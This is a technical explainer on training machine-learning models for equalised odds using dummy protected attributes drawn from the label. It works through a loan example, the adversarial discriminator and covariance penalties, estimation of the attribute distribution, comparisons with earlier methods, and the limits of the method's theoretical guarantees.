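# Training for equalised odds with dummy protected attributes drawn from the label

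## Equalised odds when the protected attribute is missing at the time of use

Equalised odds is a statistical fairness criterion for models that predict something about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It holds when, among people with the same true outcome, the model's predictions have the same distribution in every group, where groups are defined by a characteristic such as race or sex. A lender whose model meets it approves the same share of good borrowers in each group, and the same share of bad ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion to machine learning under this name. *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) proposed a way to train models towards it using artificial values of the group characteristic, called fair dummies. Training requires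 each person's real characteristic, but the finished model can make predictions without it. This matters to organisations that do not have this information about the people they decide on, or may not act on it.

### Definitions

The features X are the model's inputs, such as income, savings and payment history for a loan application. The protected attribute A defines the groups across which the predictions should be fair. The label Y is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The model's prediction Ŷ = f(X) may be a number, a yes-or-no decision or a set of probabilities for several classes.

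Equalised odds is the condition that Ŷ is independent of A given Y:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

Written out, this means that for every group a, every label y and every set S of possible predictions,

P(Ŷ ∈ S | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ∈ S | Y = y).

Predictions may still differ between groups under this condition, but only as far as the labels do. Someone who already knows that a borrower repaid learns nothing more about the model's prediction from the borrower's group. If both the label and the prediction take only the values 0 and 1, and there are two groups, the condition shrinks to two equations:

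P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

The first equation requires the two groups to have equal true positive rates, and the second requires them to have equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues call the first equation alone "equal opportunity", for cases where only the people with the good outcome are of concern. Many papers, including *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), call the full condition "separation".

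The general form of equalised odds matters when the label Y is a number, such as a patient's yearly use of medical services. It then requires the whole distribution of predictions to match across groups at every value of Y, rather than just two rates, and a dataset may have only a few people at any one value.

A model that always predicts correctly satisfies equalised odds, since Ŷ = Y does not depend on A once Y is known. A model that gives everybody the same answer also satisfies it. Equalised odds therefore does not measure how well a model predicts, and any training method has to pursue accuracy separately.

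Equalised odds is often discussed alongside demographic parity and calibration within groups. Demographic parity holds when Ŷ is independent of A, so a lender approves the same share of every group even if outcomes differ between groups. Calibration within groups holds when, in each group, a share r of the people to whom the model gives a probability r of the positive label have that label. The criteria generally conflict when groups differ in their base rates (the share of a group that has a given label). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) derives the conditions for demographic parity and equalised odds to hold together.

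### A loan example

An invented population of 1,000 loan applicants has two groups. Group 0 has 600 applicants, of whom 480 would repay, a base rate of 80%. Group 1 has 400, of whom 160 would repay, a base rate of 40%. The positive label is repayment and the positive prediction is approval. A model approves 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group 0, and 60% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 1.

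| Group | Outcome | Approved | Refused | Total | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repays | 432 | 48 | 480 | 90% |
| 0 | Defaults | 36 | 84 | 120 | 30% |
| 1 | Repays | 96 | 64 | 160 | 60% |
| 1 | Defaults | 24 | 216 | 240 | 10% |
| Both | All | 588 | 412 | 1,000 | 58.8% |

Equalised odds fails for both error rates. The true positive rate is 90% in group 0 and 60% in group 1, and the false positive rate is 30% in group 0 and 10% in group 1. Applicants who would repay are therefore four times as likely to be rejected in group 1 as in group 0, and applicants who would default are three times as likely to get the loan in group 0 as in group 1.

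The same number of approvals can be distributed so that equalised odds holds. Over both groups together, the model approves 528 of 640 repayers (82.5%) and 60 of 360 defaulters (one in six). Applying those two rates to each group separately gives 396 approved repayers and 20 approved defaulters in group 0, and 132 and 40 in group 1. Equalised odds then holds exactly. Demographic parity still fails because repayers are more common in group 0, so the lender approves 69% of group 0 and 43% of group 1. The original model approved 78% and 30%.

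The example grants the lender something that real lenders lack, namely knowledge of what the refused applicants would have done.

Gaps of this size are realistic. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, uses the records of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges had scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. With scores of 5 and above (out of 10) counted as high risk, the tool flagged 71.5% of the Black defendants recorded as reoffending within two years, against 50.4% of the White ones. Among those with no recorded reoffence, it flagged 42.3% of Black defendants and 22.0% of White defendants. A positive prediction is harmful here, so the higher false positive rate harms Black defendants, whereas in the loan example a higher false positive rate is an undeserved benefit.

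### Training, audit and use

Whether an organisation "has" the protected attribute depends on the moment. There are three that count.

During training, the developer has X, A and Y for past applicants. The learning algorithm can use A to choose between candidate models even when every candidate takes only X as input. For example, if two models are equally accurate, it can keep the one with the smaller gap in true positive rates between groups.

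An auditor checks the finished model on people whose outcomes are known. Hardt and colleagues point out that equalised odds depends only on the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y, so the auditor needs A but not the features or the workings of the model. The counts in the loan table are enough. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers a loan classifier whose only inputs are savings and occupation, and even there an auditor cannot calculate the gap in true positive rates without data that link those inputs and the outcome to the protected attribute. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise assumes that a protected attribute left out of a model's inputs is still available for a test dataset.

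The time of use, which technical papers call "test time" or "prediction time", is when somebody applies the trained model to a new person. The label is unknown at that point. The protected attribute may be missing too, because the applicant has not given it or because the law forbids its use in the decision. Without the attribute, the correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed cannot be used, because it adjusts a finished model's decisions group by group and so needs each new person's attribute.

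We consider the setting in which A is recorded for training and audit but missing at the time of use. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call procedures that use A in training but not in prediction "disparate learning processes". *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) distinguishes attribute-aware models, which take both X and A as inputs, from attribute-blind models, which take only X. A may still have strongly influenced an attribute-blind model, since the developer may have used A throughout training.

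The method of Romano and colleagues works whether or not X includes A. Their two experiments with numerical labels are attribute-blind. One predicts the use of medical services from a 2016 American survey of 15,656 people. The survey records race, which they used in training and testing but kept out of the model's inputs.

### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

Never using A, even in training, does not ensure equalised odds. This policy is usually called fairness through unawareness, and a single feature in the loan example can show why it fails.

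Suppose the lender knows only whether each applicant has held an account with the bank for at least five years. Among repayers, 90% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have such an account. Among defaulters, 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 do. A developer trains a model on this feature and the label, without A, and aims only for accuracy. Of the 588 applicants with such an account, 528 (about 90%) repay, compared with 112 of the other 412 (about 27%). The most accurate rule is therefore to approve the first group and refuse the second. This rule reproduces the loan table exactly, with gaps of 30 percentage points among repayers and 20 among defaulters.

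The problem is that having an account gives information about a person's group even when the label is known. Among repayers, 82% of those with an account belong to group 0, compared with 43% of those without one. Any rule that sorts repayers by this feature will sort them partly by group.

If X is independent of A given Y, then every model f(X) satisfies equalised odds, however it was trained. Otherwise, an attribute-blind model may or may not satisfy the criterion, and nothing in ordinary training pushes it to. A feature can be correlated with A without causing a violation, provided the label accounts for the whole correlation.

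A construction by Hardt and colleagues shows why training for accuracy tends to pick up the harmful kind of feature. One feature, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, reveals the group and has no further bearing on repayment. A second, such as the applicant's financial activity, is related to the group only through repayment. A score built on the second alone satisfies equalised odds. But the groups have different base rates, so knowing the group improves the prediction, and the most accurate score adds the first feature to the second. That score violates equalised odds, whether the developer supplies A itself or only the language.

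Hardt and colleagues compare this with a case in which the feature is income, repayment depends on income alone, and income differs between groups. The most accurate score is then income itself, which few people would call a stand-in for race, yet it also violates equalised odds. They chose the numbers so that the two cases have identical joint distributions of score, label and attribute, which means no audit based on those three quantities can distinguish them. A violation of equalised odds by an attribute-blind model therefore does not prove that the model has reconstructed the group from other inputs, and the loan example could fit either explanation.

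A is easy to reconstruct from many features. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many signals of that strength, which together allow a fairly accurate guess. If a developer removes A from a large set of features and retrains the model, the new model will use other features as a substitute and compute nearly the same function.

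Hardt and colleagues found evidence of this in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The protected attribute was race, and the outcome was whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. A lender that applies one cutoff to everybody, such as the common threshold of 620, does not use race in its decisions. But Black people who did not default were much less likely to clear that cutoff than White or Asian people who did not default.

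The Stanford chapter reports a related simulation of 5,000 people, each with a group, an underlying ability to repay, and a postcode-like proxy correlated with both. A model that takes all three as inputs gives average predictions that differ by 10.5 percentage points between the groups. A model that takes only the proxy gives a difference of 14.7 points, and the chapter attributes the increase to removing the group. The second model also lacks the ability variable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping A and should be read with caution. The simulation does show that a gap remains in a model without A, but this gap is in average predictions, so it concerns demographic parity rather than equalised odds.

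### From the criterion to the dummy method

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the idea of equal error rates to American research on educational and employment tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1973, Nancy Cole defined fairness as equal true positive rates. Three years later, Petersen and Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, which is today's equalised odds for yes-or-no decisions. They were exploring possible definitions and did not advocate this one. This research had largely died out by the end of the 1970s.

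Hardt and colleagues reintroduced the criterion in the general form of a conditional independence. At the same time, in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) arrived at a closely related notion, disparate mistreatment, and trained for it in the setting described above. Their models use the attribute during training, where a constraint limits how much errors may vary with it, but don't need it to make decisions. The following year, in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth and Gunasekar (2017) showed that correcting a finished model can give results far worse than the best fair model, and concluded that the criterion has to be applied during training. They also argued that doing this exactly is computationally intractable, and suggested a weaker condition that is easier to train for.

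Much of this work dealt with yes-or-no labels. In 2020, Romano and colleagues described training for equalised odds with numerical or multi-class labels as still relatively open, with only a few earlier attempts. They proposed giving each person in the training data a dummy attribute, drawn at random from the distribution of A among people with the same label, without regard to the prediction. Predictions paired with the dummies satisfy equalised odds by construction, so training can push the predictions paired with the real attributes to match their distribution.

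## How dummy attributes are drawn and used in training

Written as a formula, the draw that Romano and colleagues make for each person i in the training data is:

Ãᵢ ~ P(A | Y = Yᵢ)

The draw uses only the person's label and a random number, so among people with the same label the dummy is pure chance, and the prediction contains no information about it:

Ŷ ⊥ Ã | Y

This is equalised odds with Ã in place of A. It holds for every model, however unfair, because it depends only on how the developer draws the dummies.

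The dummy attributes also preserve the real relation between group and outcome. If one group defaults more often, it makes up the same share of defaulters under the dummy attributes as under the real ones. The triples (Ŷ, A, Y) and (Ŷ, Ã, Y) therefore agree on the size of each group at each label. They can differ only in how predictions are distributed across groups among people with the same label, which is what equalised odds constrains. The two distributions match if and only if the model satisfies equalised odds.

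In the loan example, 160 of the 640 repayers belong to group 1. Every repayer, whatever their real group, gets a dummy value of 1 with probability 160/640, or 25%. Every defaulter gets it with probability 240/360, or two thirds.

| Outcome | Decision | Applicants | Really in group 1 | Expected dummy members of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays | Approved | 528 | 96 | 132 |
| Repays | Refused | 112 | 64 | 28 |
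| Defaults | Approved | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Defaults | Refused | 300 | 216 | 200 |

The last two columns each add up to 400. The dummy column matches the redistribution of approvals that satisfied equalised odds. The real column has 36 fewer approved repayers and 16 fewer approved defaulters. The counts in any single draw will vary around the expected numbers, with a standard deviation of about 10 for approved repayers and 4 for approved defaulters, so gaps of this size would be distinguishable from noise.

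### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest average prediction error. Romano and colleagues add a penalty for the difference between the real and the dummy triples:

minimise over f: (1 − λ) · (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)) + λ · D[(Ŷ, A, Y), (Ŷ, Ã, Y)]

Here n is the number of people in the training data, and ℓ is the usual measure of error, such as squared error for a numerical label or cross-entropy for classes. D is large when two samples appear to come from different distributions and small when they appear to come from the same one. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training, and higher values give up more accuracy for a closer match.

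Such a penalty does not discourage a perfect predictor, because a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds and so has no violation to penalise. A conference reviewer of the paper by Romano and colleagues had asked whether it would.

For a classifier, Ŷ in this objective is the vector of class probabilities rather than the final decision. Training adjusts the model in small steps along a gradient, and a small change in the model usually leaves a yes-or-no decision unchanged, so the decision has no useful gradient. If the probabilities satisfy equalised odds, so does any decision that depends only on them, such as approval above a fixed cutoff.

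### The discriminator

Existing statistical choices for D include the maximum mean discrepancy and the energy test. Romano and colleagues instead train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the two kinds of triple apart. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

The discriminator d takes a prediction, an attribute value and a label, and returns a probability that the attribute is real. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for a classifier with two classes:

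J_d = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ log d(Ŷᵢ, Aᵢ, Yᵢ) + log(1 − d(Ŷᵢ, Ãᵢ, Yᵢ)) ]

The June 2020 preprint by Romano and colleagues omits the minus sign from this formula, but the published version includes it. Anyone who followed the preprint's formula literally would train the discriminator to be wrong.

Sohn, Song and Lin (2023), in *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes*, worked out what the best possible discriminator computes for a closely related penalty. With dummies drawn from P(A | Y), their formula reduces to

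d*(ŷ, a, y) = P(ŷ | a, y) / [ P(ŷ | a, y) + P(ŷ | y) ]

where P stands for a density if the predictions are continuous. The best discriminator thus compares how common a prediction is in one group with how common it is in all groups together, at the same label. For an approved repayer in group 1 of the loan example, this gives 60 / (60 + 82.5), or about 0.42. For a refused repayer in group 1 it gives 40 / (40 + 17.5), or about 0.70. Real members of group 1 are too rare among the approved repayers and too common among the refused ones. Under equalised odds, d* is 0.5 everywhere.

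The loss of this ideal discriminator equals 2 log 2 − 2J, where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. In the loan example, the discriminator has a loss of 1.365 and an accuracy of 55.2%, compared with 1.386 and 50% for random guessing. So it does only slightly better than guessing, even though the groups' true positive rates differ by 30 percentage points and their false positive rates by 20. A slightly undertrained discriminator could miss these gaps, and an accuracy near 50% does not prove that they are small.

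When the predictor's turn comes, its loss contains the same cross-entropy with the two classes swapped:

−(1/n) Σᵢ [ log d(Ŷᵢ, Ãᵢ, Yᵢ) + log(1 − d(Ŷᵢ, Aᵢ, Yᵢ)) ]

This term is small when the discriminator classifies dummies as real attributes and real attributes as dummies. The predictor can't change A, Ã or Y, so it can lower the term only by changing its predictions. In the loan example, that means approving more repayers and more defaulters from group 1, and fewer of both from group 0. An attribute-blind model has to do this using features that distinguish the groups.

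Lai and Guan (2024), in *FairICP*, write the method slightly differently, with the predictor trained to raise J_d and the discriminator trained to lower it. Both versions push the predictions in the same direction, but swapping the classes helps early in training, when the discriminator may be confident and right. J_d is then nearly flat as a function of the discriminator's raw score and gives the predictor almost no gradient, while the swapped loss is steep.

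### The covariance term

Training two models against each other is delicate. If the discriminator is poor, its gradient points the predictor in a useless direction, and each model's target shifts whenever the other one changes. To steady the process, Romano and colleagues add a second penalty that does not involve the discriminator:

γ · ‖cov(Ŷ, A) − cov(Ŷ, Ã)‖²

The covariance measures how strongly predictions vary linearly with the attribute. The developer can compute both covariances directly from the data, so this term gives the predictor a usable signal from the first step, even while the discriminator performs little better than chance.

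The term compares two covariances instead of pushing one to zero, which matters when base rates differ. In the loan example, with approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the covariance between approval and membership of group 1 is −0.115 with the real attributes and −0.063 with the dummies. A covariance of −0.063 remains under equalised odds because group 1 has fewer repayers. Pushing the covariance to zero would mean equal approval rates in both groups, which is demographic parity.

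Matching the covariances alone is not enough, because they leave out the label. Suppose the lender approves 416 repayers and no defaulters in group 0, and 112 repayers and 60 defaulters in group 1. Group 1 then has 172 approvals, the same as under equalised odds, and the covariance term is zero. But the true positive rates are 87% in group 0 and 70% in group 1, and the false positive rates are 0% and 25%. The surplus of approved defaulters in group 1 offsets its shortage of approved repayers. Only the discriminator, which takes the label as an input, can detect this.

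Romano and colleagues credit the covariance term with making the method less sensitive to its settings. But the values of γ listed in their supplement do not include zero, so their experiments don't show how much of the stability comes from that term.

### The algorithm

Before training starts, the developer estimates P(A | Y) from the training data and sets up a predictor f and a discriminator d, usually both neural networks. Training then runs as a loop:

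1. Draw a fresh dummy attribute Ãᵢ for every person in the training data.
2. Hold the predictor fixed and update the discriminator by several gradient steps that lower J_d.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed and update the predictor by the same number of gradient steps that lower the sum of three terms: the prediction error with weight 1 − λ, the swapped cross-entropy with weight λ, and the squared covariance difference with weight λγ.
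4. Return to step 1, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Step 1 draws new dummies each round so that chance variation in them averages out over training. In one set, the number of approved repayers with the value 1 might be 120 or 145 instead of the expected 132. A discriminator trained on that set alone could learn this deviation, and the predictor would then adapt to it. Chance variation in the real attributes does not average out, because the developer has only one sample of real people.

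The developer has to choose λ, γ and the number of gradient steps, and good values vary widely between problems. For their two datasets with numerical labels, Romano and colleagues searched λ between 0.4 and 0.9, set γ to 1, 10 or 20, and took between 40 and 80 gradient steps per turn. For a dataset with four classes, they searched λ between 0.9 and 0.999999, kept γ at 0.01 or below, and took one or two steps. They chose λ by partly manual cross-validation. A given λ does not correspond to a fixed degree of fairness, because its effect depends on the scale of the prediction error and on how well the discriminator works.

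Romano and colleagues simulated the penalty's effect on a simple model. Each person has two features, and the label is three times one of them plus noise. In group 0, which makes up 90% of the population, the second feature determines the label and varies three times as widely as the first. In group 1, the features' roles are reversed. An ordinary linear regression relies mostly on the second feature, and its typical error (root mean squared error) is 1.79 for the majority and 5.48 for the minority. After training with the penalty, the errors are 3.41 for the majority and 3.31 for the minority.

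The groups in this simulation are mirror images, so a linear model treats them alike if it gives both features the same weight. Equal weights help the minority considerably but nearly double the error for the majority, and the overall error rises from 2.40 to 3.40. The penalty encourages equal treatment however the model achieves it, and here the model achieves it partly by making worse predictions for the majority.

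### Estimating the distribution of the attribute

The construction assumes that the developer knows P(A | Y). In practice the training data have to supply an estimate.

When the label and the attribute are both discrete, counting is enough to estimate the probability of each attribute value given the label. In the loan example, the probabilities of 25% and two thirds are the shares of group 1 among repayers and defaulters, respectively.

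A numerical label needs more work, because hardly any two people may have exactly the same value. For an attribute with two values, Romano and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(A = 1 | Y = y) = p(y | A = 1) P(A = 1) / [ p(y | A = 1) P(A = 1) + p(y | A = 0) P(A = 0) ]

The group shares P(A = 1) and P(A = 0) come from counts. Kernel density estimation gives the densities p(y | A = a), which describe how common labels near y are in each group. It places a small bump on every observed value and adds the bumps into a smooth curve. Suppose 40% of patients belong to group 1, and a certain level of medical use is twice as common in group 1 as in group 0. A patient with that level of use gets the dummy value 1 with probability (2 × 0.4) / (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6), or about 57%. With a discrete label, the same rule reduces to simple counting.

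Estimates of this kind are least reliable where data are thin, such as among the few patients with very high use of medical services. A reviewer of the paper by Romano and colleagues complained that it gave very little information on this step and did not explain how to handle numerical attributes. The published version adds that quantile regression could handle an attribute such as age. This technique estimates the age below which a given share of people fall at each value of the label, and a developer can draw a dummy age by picking the share at random. The paper's experiments do not test this suggestion, because the attribute in each of its real datasets has only two values.

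Drawing several attributes at once is harder still. Lai and Guan point out that the data per combination shrinks exponentially as attributes are added. Five racial categories, two sexes and six age bands make 60 combinations, each with its own probability at every value of the label. If some attributes are categorical and others numeric, the developer has to model their joint distribution, and Sohn and colleagues argue that this may require generative models, which are notoriously hard to train. Later methods avoid this step by permuting the real attributes or reweighting simpler draws.

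If the estimated distribution of groups given the label is wrong, the dummies are still independent of the predictions given the label, because the draw ignores the predictions. But the joint distribution of group and label then differs between the dummy and real data, and a discriminator can use this difference to tell dummy triples from real ones whatever the model predicts. With an ideal discriminator, the penalty can no longer reach its usual minimum, but it is still lowest when equalised odds holds, as long as every group that occurs at a label has a nonzero probability of being drawn for that label.

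The covariance term has no such protection. Suppose the lender's developer ignored the label and gave each applicant a 40% chance of the dummy value 1. The dummies would then have zero covariance with the decisions, apart from chance. The term would therefore pull the real covariance towards zero, which pushes the model towards demographic parity. Smaller errors in the estimate push the model in the same direction, but less strongly.

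### Two earlier penalties

Romano and colleagues compared their method with two others that also add a penalty for violations of equalised odds and also work for numerical labels. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a second model, the adversary, to predict A from Ŷ and Y. In the loan example, an adversary that knew only that an applicant repaid would put the chance of group 1 at 25%. Knowing the decision as well, it would say 18% for an approved repayer and 57% for a refused one. If a fully trained adversary gains nothing from the prediction, equalised odds holds. To get there, the predictor's weights move at each step along

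∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

where L_P is the prediction error, L_A is the adversary's error, and the step goes downhill. The middle term removes the part of the accuracy step that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that improving the predictions does not also make the adversary's task easier. The last term actively raises the adversary's error.

The adversary has to learn how A depends on Y before it can detect any further information about A in the prediction, whereas the dummies supply that relation from the start. When the attribute is a number, such as age, an adversary that predicts it by least squares responds only to differences in its average. Zhang and colleagues also note that if the adversary is restricted to linear functions, the method removes only linear relationships. A discriminator takes the attribute as an input instead of predicting it, so it can in principle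 respond to any difference in distribution.

Both approaches have the difficulties of adversarial training. In their experiment on income data, Zhang and colleagues at first often got models closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. They had to increase α and shrink the predictor's step size as training went on, and they called the method "hard to get right and often touchy".

Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, use no second model. Their penalty builds on the maximal correlation coefficient, which is the highest correlation obtainable by applying a function to each of two variables. It is 0 only if the variables are independent, and it reaches 1 if one determines the other. For two yes-or-no variables, it equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. In the loan example, the coefficient between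 approval and group is 0.34 among repayers and 0.25 among defaulters.

Searching over all possible functions is impractical, so Mary and colleagues penalise an upper bound on the coefficient that they can compute from small batches of data. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a rival method, explains that this bound is a chi-squared divergence and requires estimates of the variables' densities. It criticises the fixed Gaussian kernel used for those estimates as hard to generalise to all kinds of data. It also shows mathematically that the bound can lie far above the coefficient when the correlation is strong, so the penalty may rule out models that are better than it suggests.

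The maximal correlation penalty works only when the prediction is a single number, so for the dataset with four classes, Romano and colleagues applied it to each class probability separately and added up the results. This sum can be zero even when the four probabilities together still reveal the group. The discriminator that Romano and colleagues propose takes all four probabilities at once.

### What remains at the time of use

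The protected attribute and the dummy enter training only through the penalty. Training produces a predictor f that takes only X as input. To compute f(X) for a new applicant, a lender doesn't need the applicant's group, a dummy or the discriminator.

The dummy attribute is never used as a feature. The method leaves the features unchanged and compares real with dummy attributes to test whether the predictions depend on the group more than the label explains. One reviewer of the paper by Romano and colleagues thought the method randomised the protected attribute in the data, which would make it similar to fairness through unawareness. Romano and colleagues respond to this reading in the published version. Flipping A at random and then fitting a model to the altered data would amount to unawareness, because the model would learn to ignore a meaningless column.

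If a developer does include A among the features, the finished model needs each new person's real attribute, though still not a dummy.

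## What the proofs guarantee about the trained model

The dummy method rests on a theorem about a fixed model, meaning one whose choice did not depend on the data at hand. Romano and colleagues call it Proposition 1. Let Ŷ = f(X), where X may or may not include A, and draw Ã from P(A | Y) using only the label and independent randomness. Then

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y if and only if (Ŷ, A, Y) and (Ŷ, Ã, Y) have the same distribution.

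The preprint of the paper by Romano and colleagues misprints the dummy triple as (Y, Ã, Y), with the label where the prediction should be. Only a perfect predictor would meet that condition. The conference's meta-reviewer asked for the proposition to be checked for typos, and the published version gives the triple correctly.

### The proof

One direction is immediate. The dummy triple satisfies equalised odds by construction, so a real triple with the same distribution does too.

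For the other direction, suppose that equalised odds holds and all three variables are discrete. For any prediction ŷ, group a and label y:

1. P(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a | Y = y) · P(Y = y)
2. = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y) · P(A = a | Y = y) · P(Y = y)
3. = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y) · P(Ã = a | Y = y) · P(Y = y)
4. = P(Ŷ = ŷ, Ã = a | Y = y) · P(Y = y)
5. = P(Ŷ = ŷ, Ã = a, Y = y)

Lines 1 and 5 apply the definition of conditional probability. Line 2 splits the joint probability into a product, which is valid under equalised odds. Line 3 replaces A with Ã, since both have the same distribution given the label. Line 4 turns the product back into a joint probability, which is valid because Ã is drawn without using the prediction.

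In the loan example, line 2 gives 0.825 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.132 for approved repayers in group 1, or 132 applicants in 1,000. The lender's original model approves 96 such applicants, so the argument fails at line 2 for that model.

The proposition covers only exact equality. When the two triples match only approximately, the total variation distance between them (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event) is an average over everybody. For each person, it takes the distance between the distribution of predictions in their own group and the distribution in all groups together, among people with the same label. In the loan example the average is 0.104. The average can be small even when the distance is large for a group that makes up a small share of the people with some label.

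### From a fixed model to a trained one

Romano and colleagues write that, "informally speaking", they expect equalised odds to hold approximately for future people when the two distributions are close on the training set. The proposition does not guarantee this, for several reasons.

Because the training data are a finite sample, a model can satisfy equalised odds exactly and still show a gap between groups in that sample. In the loan example, a model with a true positive rate of 82.5% in both groups would typically show a gap of about 3.5 percentage points among the 640 repayers by chance. Training makes the sample a less reliable guide to fairness on new people, because it selects the model that does best on that same sample. A large network that memorised every training label would have Ŷ = Y throughout the training data, so the penalty would have nothing to correct, whatever errors the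 network made on new people. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) measured this loss of fairness for several training methods on the COMPAS data, with gender as the protected attribute. All of them produced models that were less fair on new data than on the training data, especially when the training sample was small.

The developer also has only an estimate of P(A | Y), and an error in it leaves a difference between real and dummy triples that no model can remove. If the estimated share of group 1 among repayers is 30% instead of the true 25%, even a perfectly fair model has a total variation distance of 0.032 between the two, about a third of the distance for the original unfair model.

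The discriminator may be too weak to detect a violation. Suppose it is a logistic regression with one weight each for the prediction, the attribute and the label. Each of the three has the same distribution in the real and the dummy data, and only their combinations differ, so the best such discriminator assigns every example a 50% probability of being real, however unfair the model is. In experiments with numerical labels, Romano and colleagues used a network with 30 hidden units, which can represent combinations, but no theorem shows that training will find the ones that reveal a violation.

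No theorem shows that the training game converges within the set number of rounds. Sohn and colleagues, whose method has the same structure, suggest saving copies of the model during training and deploying the copy that best combines accuracy and fairness.

Finally, the weight λ buys fairness only up to a point. Suppose training did find f*, the exact minimiser of the objective for the whole population. A constant model f₀ has no penalty, so

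(1 − λ) L(f*) + λ D(f*) ≤ (1 − λ) L(f₀)

and therefore

D(f*) ≤ [(1 − λ) / λ] · [L(f₀) − L(f*)]

where L is the average prediction error and D the penalty. In the loan example, with the account as the only feature and cross-entropy as the error, the second bracket is at most 0.219. For λ = 0.9, the bound on the penalty is 0.024. Ordinary training without any penalty already gives 0.021, measured with an ideal discriminator, so the bound is worthless at this setting. At λ = 0.99 it falls to 0.002, which would be a real improvement.

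Romano and colleagues concede that, for numerical and multi-class labels, nobody knows how to certify that a model satisfies equalised odds exactly or to bound its violation precisely, so their models "do not come with any formal guarantee". A reviewer of their paper had called the framework heuristic for the same reason. The reviewer later accepted their reply on this point, but the concession remains in the published version.

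### Whether a useful model can satisfy the criterion

All this assumes that a fair model exists. Equalised odds always holds for constant predictions, which are useless to a lender, and for perfect predictions, which a lender can't achieve. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) asked when a deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same inputs, can satisfy the criterion and still be informative. They assume that A and Y are dependent, that every combination of group and label occurs, and that the features carry information about the label.

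For a numerical label, their condition is that the quantity

Q(a, y, ŷ) = ∫ δ(ŷ − f(a, x)) p(x | a, y) dx

has the same value in every group a, for every label y and prediction ŷ. The delta function δ picks out the feature values that the model maps to ŷ, so Q is the density of those values in group a at label y. For classification there are two conditions. Every predicted class must occur in every group, which excludes constant models. And the feature values that lead to a given class must have the same total probability in every group, at each label.

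Apart from excluding constant models, these conditions restate equalised odds in terms of the features. They make clear that a single function must balance the groups at every label and every prediction at once. Tang and Zhang conclude that deterministic models generally can't do this, but that is a judgement about typical data, and the theorems don't prove it.

The result for linear models assumes that a feature X depends linearly on A, and that the label Y depends linearly on X and on an unrecorded variable that may also vary with A. If the noise in X and the noise in Y are not both Gaussian, no linear combination of A and X with a nonzero weight on X satisfies equalised odds. If both are Gaussian, exactly one ratio of the weights does. For example, let X be A plus Gaussian noise, and let Y be X plus Gaussian noise of the same variance. At label y, the prediction X − A/2 averages y/2 in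 every group, and equalised odds holds. The prediction X averages (y + a)/2, which depends on the group a. A fair linear model therefore exists in this example, but it needs A at the time of use.

Randomness can help where deterministic rules fail. Tang and Zhang give an example with two groups and one yes-or-no feature:

| Label | Group 0: share with the feature | Group 1: share with the feature |
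|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 70% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% |

Within each group, a deterministic rule can follow the feature, reverse it or ignore it. With deterministic rules, the two groups have equal error rates only if the model predicts the same for everybody. Randomising in group 1 allows another solution. For example, the model could predict 1 in group 0 exactly when the feature is present, and in group 1 with a probability of 28% when the feature is present and 68% when it is absent. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%.

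Tang and Zhang prove that, under mild assumptions, some informative randomised model satisfies equalised odds, for both yes-or-no and numerical labels. Meeting this constraint can make predictions much less accurate. In the example, group 1 could have had rates of 80% and 30% under its own rule. With 500 people simulated from this population, an unconstrained logistic regression was 71% accurate but had a gap of 100 percentage points between the groups, because it in effect predicted the more common label in each. A deterministic method trained for fairness reached 55% accuracy with a gap of 34 points, and a randomised one reached 54% with a gap of 3. No fair rule could exceed 60% accuracy. Two people with identical files may also get different answers from a randomised model, which Tang and Zhang acknowledge as a concern when the stakes are high.

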